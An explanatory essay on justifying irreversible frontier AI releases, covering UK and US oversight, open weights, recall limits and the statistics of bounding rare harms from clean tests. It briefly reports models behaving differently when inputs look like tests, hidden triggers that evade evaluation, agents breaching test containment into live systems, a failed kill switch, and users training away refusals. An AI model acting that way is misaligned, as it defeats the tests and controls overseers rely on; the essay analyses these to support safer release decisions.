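# Justifying irreversible releases of frontier AI models when deployment cannot be reproduced in testing

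## Which releases cannot be undone and what tests cannot reproduce

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta train and test these models, then decide whether to release them, which means giving people outside the company access. A release can be a hosted service, where the model runs on a company's servers and users send it requests, or an open-weight release, where the developer publishes the model's parameters (its weights) so that anyone can copy, run and modify it. A release is irreversible if the developer cannot withdraw it, or if some of its possible harms would remain after withdrawal.

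A developer can get the best evidence about how a model behaves with millions of users only by releasing the model, but needs evidence to justify the release beforehand. It therefore has to rely on tests. How strong the test evidence must be depends on how much the developer could undo if the tests turned out to be wrong.

### Who decides, and between which options

In Britain, developers decide whether to release a model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the government body that tests models before launch. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 13 October 2026 that the institute cannot stop a company from publishing a model, even one AISI considers dangerous. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026), AISI depends entirely on companies choosing to hand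 over their models. The committee's November report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists "insufficient safeguards for irreversible release" among ten gaps in the British framework. Developers had assured the MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but the Society for Computers & Law's summary of the findings, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, notes that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them.

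The American position is less clear. A former White House staffer argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the government's nominally voluntary testing programme works as compulsory licensing, and that nobody, including officials, knows what a company must do to get the licence. That is one commentator's reading, but it has some support from Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, which reports that earlier in 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

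A developer can keep a model for internal use, give limited access to chosen customers, open a hosted service to everybody, let other companies host the model, or publish the weights. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* raises another option, releasing some weights only to verified parties. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety, and found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release an advanced model openly. In a staged release, the developer widens access step by step and makes a decision before each step.

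The decision also starts before the launch date. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, pointed out in January 2025 that an unreleased model can do damage if thieves steal its weights, employees misuse it, or an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) pursues goals nobody gave it. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, METR therefore asks developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include frontier developers, likewise says in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) that the timing of tests should depend partly on how reversible a deployment is.

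### Copies, consequences and dependence

The most obvious obstacle to withdrawing a model is that copies of its weights may already be in circulation. Once a developer publishes the weights, it loses control of them, as Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Any company with servers can then offer the model to its own customers, so there is no single operator who could recall it. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* counts this wide hosting as a benefit because competition between hosts lowers prices.

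People also modify the copies. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, said that some users routinely download open models, train away their refusals and upload the result. He said this retraining costs a few thousand dollars at most, and that a search of Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, turns up about 15,000 uncensored ones. That count excludes modified copies kept private, and the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) noted that such changes are hard to monitor unless somebody publishes them.

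Harm already done and knowledge already passed on can outlast any kind of release. Switching off a server does not make a user forget a method or put stolen data back. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, argues that this matters legally because insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume that somebody can pay for the damage afterwards, and nobody can pay for a catastrophe. This applies to both hosted and open models, although the host of a model can at least stop further users.

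Dependence develops more slowly, as people and institutions build their work around a model until withdrawing it does damage of its own. *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities*, from British MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, cites recent US restrictions on AI models as a reason not to rely on allies for critical technology. The committee was worried about losing access, but dependence also affects safety, because a developer or government will hesitate to withdraw a model that hospitals or ministries cannot do without. The developer's finances can have a similar effect. The Common Dreams piece repeats a report that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over a decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable, and argues that this weighs against any pause.

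The options come out differently on the three scales:

| Release option | Can the developer recall the weights? | What would outlast withdrawal? | Who would depend on the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Yes, unless someone steals them | Misuse by staff; actions of agents on outside systems | The developer's own teams |
| Limited access | Yes, unless someone steals them | What a small, known group did or learned | A few organisations, perhaps heavily |
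| Hosted by the developer | Yes, unless someone steals them | What any user did or learned | The public, more so with time |
| Hosted by other companies | Only as far as contracts and the hosts' cooperation allow | What any user did or learned | The public, and the hosts' business customers |
| Weights for verified parties | Only if every holder complies and none leaks | What the holders and their users did or learned | The holders, who can keep running their copies |
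| Open weights | No | What anyone did or learned, including with modified copies | Anyone; users keep the model whatever the developer does |

The ranking in the last column differs from that in the other columns. Open weights are the worst option for recall but protect users best against a sudden cut-off.

TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports how representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic told the October hearing they would respond if the British intelligence services or AISI warned them about a model. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI said that if OpenAI controlled the model, it could halt deployment or training, or give up the release. Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic said his company would withdraw a model from the market if one of the agencies presented convincing evidence of danger. Both added that switching a model off depends on who makes it available,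 because models may run on other firms' infrastructure, which the developer does not fully control.

This is more candid than what Parliament heard in 2023, when a House of Lords committee asked Meta and Microsoft whether they could recall an unsafe model. PC Gamer's *Microsoft and Meta bosses were asked outright by a UK government committee* reports that Meta's representative talked about the responsibilities of those who deploy models, and Microsoft's did not answer. Still, the 2026 statements are promises that depend on two conditions, convincing evidence and control, and Anthropic's does not specify who decides whether the evidence is convincing. Even full control does not guarantee that a model can be stopped quickly. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) describes an incident on 20 September in which an automated kill switch failed and a model ran for over two hours until engineers stopped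 it by hand.

A national government has even less reach. British ministers rejected a proposed emergency shutdown power that same month. A spokesperson said this was because blocking models in the UK would not prevent their misuse elsewhere (LBC, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack*, 2026).

### Why a test does not repeat deployment

If a developer cannot count on undoing a release, the tests before it matter more. These tests differ from deployment in several ways, and more testing of the same kind removes only some of those differences.

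A language model may refuse a request now and comply with the same request a minute later, because it assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text and the software usually draws one at random. The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to vary their prompts for this reason. If a request has a 1% chance of getting past the model's refusals each time it is sent, a tester who sends it once will almost certainly record a pass, but a user who sends it a hundred times has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

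Users also make requests that no tester thought of. Such a gap between the situations tested and those met in use is called distribution shift. Booth-Smith conceded as much at the hearing, where, according to LBC's *OpenAI 'not racing to the bottom' on AI safety, MPs told*, he called Anthropic's deployed models safe and added that the company is "learning a lot as we go about how these models are used".

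Attackers deliberately widen the gap. Casper says the best refusal training now uses over a million GPU hours (hours of work by a specialised AI chip) to find weaknesses automatically and train against them. The trained model resists the attacks found in that search, but after launch people can learn from failed attacks, try new ones and share those that work. This is less of a concern for well-defended hosted services, since Casper thinks a closed model with the full set of safeguards can be very secure, though not perfectly so. He does not extend that confidence to open weights.

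Even if nobody adapts, tests can miss rare failures that appear at the scale of deployment. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 1% chance of appearing in a test of 100,000 conversations, but a service that handles 100 million conversations a day would produce it about ten times a day. A test with no failures sets only an upper limit on the failure rate, called the zero-failure bound, and that limit can be far higher than such a service could tolerate.

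When an agent uses tools in a test, it usually works on an imitation of a computer system, where deleting a file destroys only a copy. In deployment it works on real systems, which have owners and other software that reacts to changes. The separation between the two has sometimes failed. According to Fladgate's summary, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed containment failures, and in some cases the models reached live systems. A test can therefore have irreversible consequences itself.

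Finally, people may not use the same system that the developer tested. Between test and launch, a developer may train the model further, rewrite its standing instructions, change its filters or connect new tools. The Commons committee wants any material change in capabilities, safeguards or use to trigger a new assessment. Such a rule cannot keep up with open-weight models, because other people make the changes. Tech Policy Press reports that when Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, the model answered. This does not show that the instructions would have worked, but it shows that developers can learn little about an altered copy by testing the original's refusals. Even an unaltered model may behave differently when its input looks like a test, a problem that researchers call evaluation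 awareness.

### Tests that nobody reruns and conditions that nobody can restore

People use "cannot be reproduced" for two situations that call for different remedies.

Suppose a developer reports that its model refused 99.8% of a set of dangerous requests, but does not publish the requests, the grading rules or the weights. Outsiders cannot check the figure because the developer has chosen to withhold these materials. If AISI had the model, its settings and the questions, it could run the test again. Business Standard mentions an earlier report that Anthropic did not share the latest version of its Mythos model with AISI, and says that Washington asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to hold new models back from the institute until US authorities had reviewed them. There may be good security reasons for some of this secrecy, but it does not make the experiment impossible to repeat.

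Even if a developer saves the weights, the settings and every log, it cannot reproduce the first months of a deployment, because the world will have changed, partly as a result of the release itself. Booth-Smith told MPs that Mythos was finding tens of thousands of software vulnerabilities a month. Once the owners of that software repair it, no later test can run on the same internet. Users also learn what the model is good for, criminals learn what it will not do, and competitors catch up (Casper puts open models about six months behind closed ones).

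Outsiders who are given access to withheld test materials can examine them, but they still cannot recreate deployment conditions that no longer exist. A developer that is asked for its test materials does not address the request by replying that deployment cannot be repeated.

### Failures per interaction and catastrophes per release

A harm rate is the frequency of a defined harmful event per stated unit, and most confusion about such rates comes from the unit. Let *p* be the probability that a single interaction goes wrong in some defined way, and *N* the number of interactions. If *p* is the same every time and the interactions are independent of each other, the probability of at least one failure is

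1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, or approximately 1 − e^(−*pN*) when *p* is small.

If *p* is one in a billion, the chance of at least one failure is 63% over a billion interactions and above 99.99% over ten billion.

However, a failure is usually not a catastrophe. Casper's group counts an AI-enabled terrorism incident as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model's forbidden answer can lead to an event of that size only if someone wants to cause it, has the materials and skill, and isn't stopped. A release can therefore be almost certain to produce forbidden answers but unlikely to lead to a disaster.

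The independence assumption is the weaker part of the calculation. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model can guide a novice through making a certain weapon. If it can, somebody will succeed within ten billion interactions, and if it cannot, nobody ever will. The probability of catastrophe is then 5%, which averages to one expected catastrophe per 200 billion interactions and looks very safe. If use doubles, the formula applied to that average rate gives about 9.5%, but the true probability is still 5%, because the uncertainty is about a single fact that is the same in every conversation. Counting more harmless conversations does little to settle whether the model has this ability if none of them came from a person who was seriously trying to make the weapon.

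The rate per interaction is the right measure for frequent, limited harms, such as wrong advice about medicines. The developer can count cases, correct the model and see whether the count falls. For a catastrophe, the right measure is the probability per release, and each release happens only once.

An irreversible release can raise this probability by keeping a model available for longer. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a model has a 1% chance of contributing to a catastrophe in each year it remains available. The total risk is 1% for a hosted model that its developer retires after a year, but 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, for open weights that circulate for ten years, and no one can withdraw those weights to stop the risk from accumulating. The yearly risk would not really be constant. It might fall as defences improve or newer models make the old one irrelevant, or rise as people find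 better ways to use the copies they already have.

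## What repeated trials can show about rare harm

The simplest way to estimate a harm rate before release is to run the model many times and divide the number of failures by the number of trials. For rare harms there are often no failures, so the estimated rate is zero, and launching a model on that basis would be reckless. Doctors have the same problem with complications that no patient has had yet, and engineers have it with parts that have never broken. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes how both fields commonly report an upper limit on the rate instead.

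### Deriving the zero-failure bound

Suppose that every conversation has the same probability *p* of failing and that no conversation affects another. The probability that all of *n* conversations pass is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher *p* is, the less likely a clean test becomes, and the zero-failure bound is the value of *p* at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

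*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A developer who wants 99% confidence instead of 95% uses 4.6/*n*. Here, 95% confidence means that if the true rate were above 3/*n*, fewer than 5% of such tests would find no harm. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below 3/*n*, because that probability also depends on what one believed before the test.

A model that completes 1 million test conversations without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 3 in a million. At that rate, it would fail about 30,000 times in 10 billion conversations after release. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 9.5% chance (1 − e^(−0.1)) of appearing in a test of this size, but it would occur about 1,000 times in the 10 billion conversations after release.

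Most safety tests use far fewer than a million conversations. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) put the typical evaluation set at hundreds to thousands of queries and deployment at billions a day. They propose a way to extrapolate from evaluation to deployment.

Small tests are still useful for common harms. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 clean prompts are enough to rule out a harm rate of 1%, and AdvBench, a public benchmark for harmful requests, has 520 prompts. For rarer harms, the same benchmark is nearly useless. Suppose someone thinks a model's harm rate is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or half that. After 520 clean prompts, they should still give the higher rate a probability of about 44%. Kaur also calculates that for harm rates below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean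 prompts would shift the odds between a rate and half that rate by less than a factor of two.

### When the trials are not what the formula assumes

The bound holds only if the trials are independent, come from the same distribution as deployment, and run on the system that users will get, and if the grader catches every failure. Distribution shift, discussed below, is the most serious problem, but the other conditions may also fail.

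Test conversations are often variations on a smaller number of scenarios. Suppose a million conversations consist of 10,000 scenarios with 100 rewordings each, and all the rewordings of a scenario pass or fail together. The developer then has 10,000 independent trials, and the bound rises from 3 in a million to 3 in 10,000. Real test sets probably fall between this case and one where every conversation is independent.

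Failures of conventional software also cluster. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, explain that a run of similar inputs can keep a program in conditions it handles badly, and that one error can corrupt its internal state and lead to more. They also found that in some scenarios a perfect record justifies less confidence than a record with some failures. An assessor who suspects that trials are linked may take a perfect record as a sign that the test never reached the conditions in which the system fails, and a few isolated failures would make that explanation less likely.

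The formula also holds only if the developer chose *n* in advance and ran the test once. Suppose a developer runs a batch of *n* conversations, finds a failure, applies a patch that does nothing, and repeats this with new batches until one has no failures. If the true failure rate is exactly 3/*n*, each batch has about a 5% chance of passing, so the developer is more likely than not to get a passing batch within 14 tries.

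Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, remove part of this problem with a bound that a developer can check after every trial, stopping as soon as it is low enough. It is an upper bound on the probability that the next output contains a kind of failure that has not appeared before. They reason that a developer can repair known kinds or plan for them. On records of real coding agents, the bound was tighter than those based on the Good-Turing estimator, a 1953 method for estimating the probability that the next animal belongs to an unseen species. But if no failure has appeared, no valid 95% bound can be lower than the simple bound.

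Changing a model limits what earlier trials can show. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how much worse it can make a system. Suppose a developer has a million clean conversations with one version, retrains the model, and then has 10,000 more clean conversations. The new trials alone support a bound of 3 in 10,000. To count the old ones too, the developer needs a separate argument that retraining made nothing worse.

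Finally, a human or automated grader has to recognise each failure. If the grader catches a share *s* of failures, a test in which it finds none bounds only the rate of failures it would catch, and the bound on all failures becomes 3/(*sn*). A grader that catches half of them doubles the bound. If the grader misses a whole category, such as chemical instructions with a subtle but dangerous addition, *s* is zero for that category and the test gives no upper bound on how often those failures occur.

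Estimates of rare harm also depend on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies a measured failure rate by the expected number of queries under three definitions of failure, the narrowest covering only harmful answers and the broadest including gibberish. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examined records that count a safety monitor's failures without separating false alarms from missed dangers. They found that such records could support dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tried to use them conservatively. A chatbot log that counts needless refusals and dangerous answers as the same kind of error has a similar weakness.

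### Situations that the test did not contain

Let *e* be the share of deployment that is unlike anything in the test. For the remaining share, 1 − *e*, the clean trials still support a bound of 3/*n*. For the untested share they support no bound at all, so in the worst case the model fails every time. The bound for the whole deployment is therefore

(1 − *e*) × 3/*n* + *e*.

With a million clean trials and *e* = 1%, this bound is just over 1%, or about 100 million failures in 10 billion conversations instead of 30,000. More trials of the same kind hardly help, because the first term shrinks towards zero while the second stays at 1%. Without distribution shift, about 300 clean trials would give the same bound. The untested share would have to be below about 3 in a million to add no more to the bound than the tested share does, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that about the public's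 use of a new model.

The formula allows for a model failing in every unfamiliar situation because the trials cannot rule this out, even though nobody expects it. For a cautious estimate, Littlewood and Strigini likewise recommend supposing that the system fails whenever a doubtful assumption in a reliability argument is false.

What would rescue the bound is a limit on how badly the model behaves in the untested situations. If its failure rate there is at most *k* times the bound for the tested ones, the overall bound becomes

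3/*n* × (1 + *e*(*k* − 1)).

With *e* = 1% and *k* = 100, this is about 6 in a million, only twice the original figure. But it is hard to find a reason to believe that *k* is 100 rather than 100,000. The clean trials cannot provide one, because none of them came from the situations in question.

A developer who knows how the test differs from deployment can partly adjust for the difference. If medical questions make up 1% of the test but 10% of real use, the developer can give them more weight. Li and colleagues extend their method to tests whose mix of tasks differs from that of deployment. But weighting cannot correct for situations that had no chance of appearing in the test.

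Small differences between testing and deployment can change whether a model gives a harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open-weight models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most probable answer to each request, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one. Errors by the automatic grader may explain part of that increase, since a grader that wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers would flag about 63% of requests even if every answer were harmless. Ordinary rewording, with no attempt to deceive the model, could also change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so finding no harm with one wording is weak evidence that another wording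 is safe.

The shift can also change how often a trigger for a particular behaviour appears. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers models with a hidden trigger that is rare in tests and common in deployment. Suppose the trigger appears in one test conversation in a million but in one real conversation in a hundred. A test of a million conversations then has about a 37% chance of never including it. Srivastava proves that no evaluator who sees only inputs and outputs can reliably estimate such a model's deployment risk if the expected number of triggers in the test is small. The proof concerns the worst case and does not show that any released model has such a trigger. However, evaluation awareness could produce the same pattern if a model behaved differently whenever its input looked like real use.

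### Why very low failure rates are out of reach

Aircraft engineers ran into these limits decades before AI developers did. Civil aviation requires catastrophic failures to occur less than about once per billion flight hours, and by the early 1990s computers were taking over critical functions. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center asked how long it would take to demonstrate such a rate by testing.

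A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before its first failure. Waiting for that failure would take more than a million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000, and a single failure would still give a very imprecise estimate of the failure rate.

Butler and Finelli then examined two proposed shortcuts. One was to find and remove bugs, plot the falling failure rate and extend the line. They tried this with data from an experiment in which six repairs had cut one program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. According to the fitted line, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the aviation standard, and the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

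The other shortcut was redundancy. If separate teams write three versions of a program and the system follows the majority, it fails only when at least two versions fail together. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, at least two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. At very low failure rates, a test with no joint failures cannot establish independence either. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that would fail together once in 10 billion hours if they were independent, but actually do so once in 10 million. A century of testing would probably not reveal the difference.

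A developer who puts a filter on top of a model's refusals can make the same mistake. If each safeguard misses 1 attack in 1,000, together they miss 1 in a million only when their misses are independent. An attack written in an obscure code might get past both for the same reason.

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can process them quickly in a test. Looking back at their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that cheap computing had made very large tests feasible for some systems. They thought the main doubt was now whether the simulated environment and the program that judged the answers could be trusted. The number of trials also remains a problem for a popular language model. Although a developer can run thousands of test conversations at once, the model does not receive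 inputs slowly in use, because the service also runs thousands of conversations at once. A test that could limit the expected failures to a handful would therefore be about as large as the deployment.

They also wrote that the limit of testing depends on the system and the available evidence, rejecting a common reading of their work that the limit is fixed at a figure such as one failure in 10,000 uses. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, similarly argued that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

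### How far a clean record reaches

In a 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics to ask how long a clean record should be expected to continue. In this approach, an observer starts with a range of beliefs about the failure rate (a prior) and revises them as results come in.

Take an observer who considers every failure rate between 0 and 1 equally likely beforehand, which is called a uniform prior. The probability of *m* more clean trials after *n* clean ones is the average of (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁺ᵐ over all values of *p*, divided by the average of (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The two averages are 1/(*n* + *m* + 1) and 1/(*n* + 1), so the answer is

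(*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1).

For the next trial, *m* is 1 and the formula gives (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is close to 1 when *n* is large. When *m* equals *n*, it gives almost one half. After a million clean conversations, there is therefore only about an even chance that the next million will all be clean. The chance that the next 10 billion will all be clean is about 1 in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini obtained the same result for running time, finding that a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000.

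A uniform prior treats a failure rate of 90% as no less plausible than one of 1%, and a developer knows more than that about its model. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that such priors are unrealistic and worked out what prior a better-informed observer would need. In their example, the system must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but it has been tested for only 1,000. One prior that meets this requirement after the test gives the system a 46% chance of lasting a million hours beforehand. The failure-free test raises that to 50%, so nearly all the confidence comes from the prior.

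### What evidence about design can add

The best reply to the pessimists is that evidence about a system's design and mechanism can provide the confidence that trials cannot. Engineers trust bridges and aircraft that they could never test for a million years because they understand how these things work.

A method called conservative Bayesian inference shows how much such evidence has to contribute. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains the reason for it: with few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and a made-up prior can be dangerous. The assessor therefore commits to one limited belief, for instance 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most some target *g*, and the method finds the most pessimistic prior consistent with it. If *θ* is that initial confidence and *b* is the highest acceptable rate, the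 confidence after *n* clean trials that the rate is no higher than *b* is at least

*θ*(1 − *g*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *g*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *b*)ⁿ].

Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a model fails at most once in a billion conversations, and the requirement is at most once in 10 million. A million trials without a failure raise the guaranteed confidence that the model meets the requirement from 90% to about 91%. If the assessor starts at 50%, the same trials raise it to about 52%. Getting from 90% to 99% takes about 24 million clean trials. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that high initial confidence could reduce the testing needed for self-driving cars to a feasible amount, but that initial confidence needs its own justification.

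Testing can be pointless if an assessor starts with too little confidence in a system. Salako and Zhao allowed for doubts about whether trials were independent, and found that below a certain starting level of confidence, favourable results would eventually reduce the assessor's confidence that the system was reliable enough.

A good track record is the easiest justification to offer, but it is weak evidence. If a development method has produced ten safe systems out of ten, the uniform prior gives a probability of 11/12, or about 92%, that the next one will be safe. Littlewood and Strigini considered even this kind of calculation optimistic, because it assumes the new product is similar to the old ones, and nobody had a convincing measure of similarity for software. Mathematical proof can provide stronger evidence, but it applies to a formal description of the system, which may not match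 the real system or may leave out conditions it meets. Simplicity also helps. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini noted that a nuclear protection system can in principle consist of a few lines of code, which engineers might hope to get entirely right. A frontier model has billions of parameters set by training, and nobody can check them for mistakes by reading them.

The reply therefore requires evidence from outside the clean trials that concerns the system actually being released and covers situations nobody tested. The last condition is the hardest to meet. A model's record of refusing to delete a database is evidence from trials, but if its account has no permission to delete anything, there is reason to expect the database to survive unusual conversations too, provided the permissions work. Srivastava names architectural constraints, guarantees from training, interpretability (the study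 of a model's internal workings) and monitoring after launch as possible sources of such evidence. A strict limit on permissions is realistic for a hosted agent. No comparable mechanism can ensure that a model will never give useful help with a weapon, unless the model lacks the knowledge, which developers would then have to establish.

Littlewood and Strigini also suggested designing the wider system so that its safety doesn't depend on an extremely low software failure rate. They cited British nuclear guidelines that never allowed designers to assume safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so designers had reason to add separate, redundant protection. A company that hosts its own model can do something similar with filters, account checks and staff who investigate alarms. It can also start with few users and add more if the model runs without incident. After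 an open-weight release, whoever runs a copy decides whether to keep any of those protections.

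## Probability and choice when there is only one trial

A developer releases each model only once, and a catastrophe either follows or doesn't, so the developer cannot check the probability of catastrophe by counting failures. It still has to act on some view of that probability, even if the view is that the probability can be ignored.

### What a probability means for a single event

On the frequency reading, a probability is the share of cases in a group that turn out a certain way. Such a probability is easy to check, but it describes a group, and the frequency for a single release can only be 0% or 100%. On the propensity reading, a probability is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome. A radium atom has a certain tendency to decay within a year, even if nobody observes other radium atoms. A release might have such a tendency too, but nobody knows how to measure it without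 looking at other releases.

The third reading treats a probability as a degree of belief, which a person could express as betting odds. Experts who estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe usually mean this. One outcome is weak evidence of whether such an estimate was sensible. If one adviser gives a 1% chance of disaster, another gives 30%, and nothing goes wrong, the result favours the first adviser's estimate by a factor of only 1.4 (0.99/0.70).

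Someone estimating a probability from evidence has to decide which past cases are similar enough to the new one to count. These cases are its reference class. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, explains that people can classify the same event in several ways, and its probability can change with the classification.

Suppose a developer plans to publish the weights of a model that can carry out cyberattacks without human help. The table gives invented figures for four classes that each include this release.

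| Reference class | Past releases | Followed by a serious incident | Share | Chance of a first catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All language models | 400 | 4 | 1% | 0.25% |
| Open-weight models | 40 | 2 | 5% | 2.4% |
| This developer's models | 10 | 0 | 0% | 8.3% |
| Models that can carry out cyberattacks alone | 5 | 2 | 40% | 14% |

The share of releases followed by a serious incident ranges from 0% to 40%, depending on the class. The last column shows the chance that the next release will cause a catastrophe, assuming that none of the *n* past releases did. With a uniform prior, this chance is 1/(*n* + 2). It depends only on the size of the class, so a developer can lower it by counting more old, harmless models. Narrowing the class does not solve the problem, because this developer may never have published the weights of a model with such abilities, and an empty class gives no frequency.

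Philosophers have usually treated the reference class problem as a problem for the frequency reading of probability, but Hájek argues that versions of the propensity and degree-of-belief readings have it too. Devanesan (2023) similarly argues in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* that a doctor who calls a patient's risk a degree of belief still has to decide which objective considerations should shape it. Allowing any belief that is consistent with a person's other beliefs would avoid the problem, but then nobody else would have a reason to accept that person's probability.

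*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can minimise the problem for a system that makes many individual predictions at once, though they cannot solve it for one individual. These tools can therefore help a company predict failures across millions of conversations, but not decide on a single release. For that decision, the company can still calculate the probability for several plausible classes and see whether its choice changes. If it would refuse to release at 0.25% as well as at 14%, it does not need to settle which class is right.

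### When the safety argument itself may be wrong

Scientists who cannot count cases sometimes derive a probability from theory instead, and the result can be far lower than any number of trials could support. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that such a figure is conditional. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, it gives the probability of the catastrophe on the assumption that the report's argument is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the soundness of the argument. Then

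P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*) P(not *A*).

The report gives only P(*X*|*A*), the probability of disaster if its argument is sound, which is one in a billion. Suppose the argument looks very solid and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the chance of disaster if it is flawed is also 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the probability of disaster, making the total just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

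A smaller calculated probability would not help. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, would cause a black-hole disaster. If that figure replaced one in a billion in the example, the total would still be about one in a million.

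The chance that the argument is flawed may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They distinguish mistakes in the background theory, in the model of the particular situation and in the calculation. In the 1954 American nuclear test Castle Bravo, the model was wrong. The designers understood the underlying physics and knew the stakes were high, but they left out the contribution of one kind of lithium. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15.

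If a moderate risk estimate is flawed, the true risk could just as well be lower as higher, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall and a great deal of room to rise. Some have objected that this reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that without any plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel. They also apply the method to their own paper and find that even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's figure should stand, the overall estimate is about one in 10 million, a hundred times what the report gave.

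The weak point is P(*X*|not *A*), the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed, because there is rarely any evidence from which to estimate it. If it were one in a billion instead of 1 in 1,000, a flaw would hardly matter. A value that low may be reasonable for a far-fetched danger, but it is harder to defend for an AI model whose developer argues that it lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon. If that argument is wrong, the model does have the knowledge, and some people will want to use it. With a 1% chance of a flaw and a 5% chance of disaster if there is one, the risk is at least 1 in 2,000, however small it would be if the argument were sound.

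A second argument reduces the risk if it can hold when the first one fails. But arguments by the same team about the same model tend to share assumptions, which makes the reduction smaller, as it does with redundant software.

### The atmosphere and the colliders

Scientists have had to decide more than once whether to run an experiment that somebody feared might destroy the world. In the 1940s, physicists at Los Alamos, where the United States designed its atomic bombs, asked whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Emil Konopinski and two colleagues analyzed the question and concluded that it was unreasonable to expect this. They gave no probability, but they conceded that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way than they had assumed, and recommended further work.

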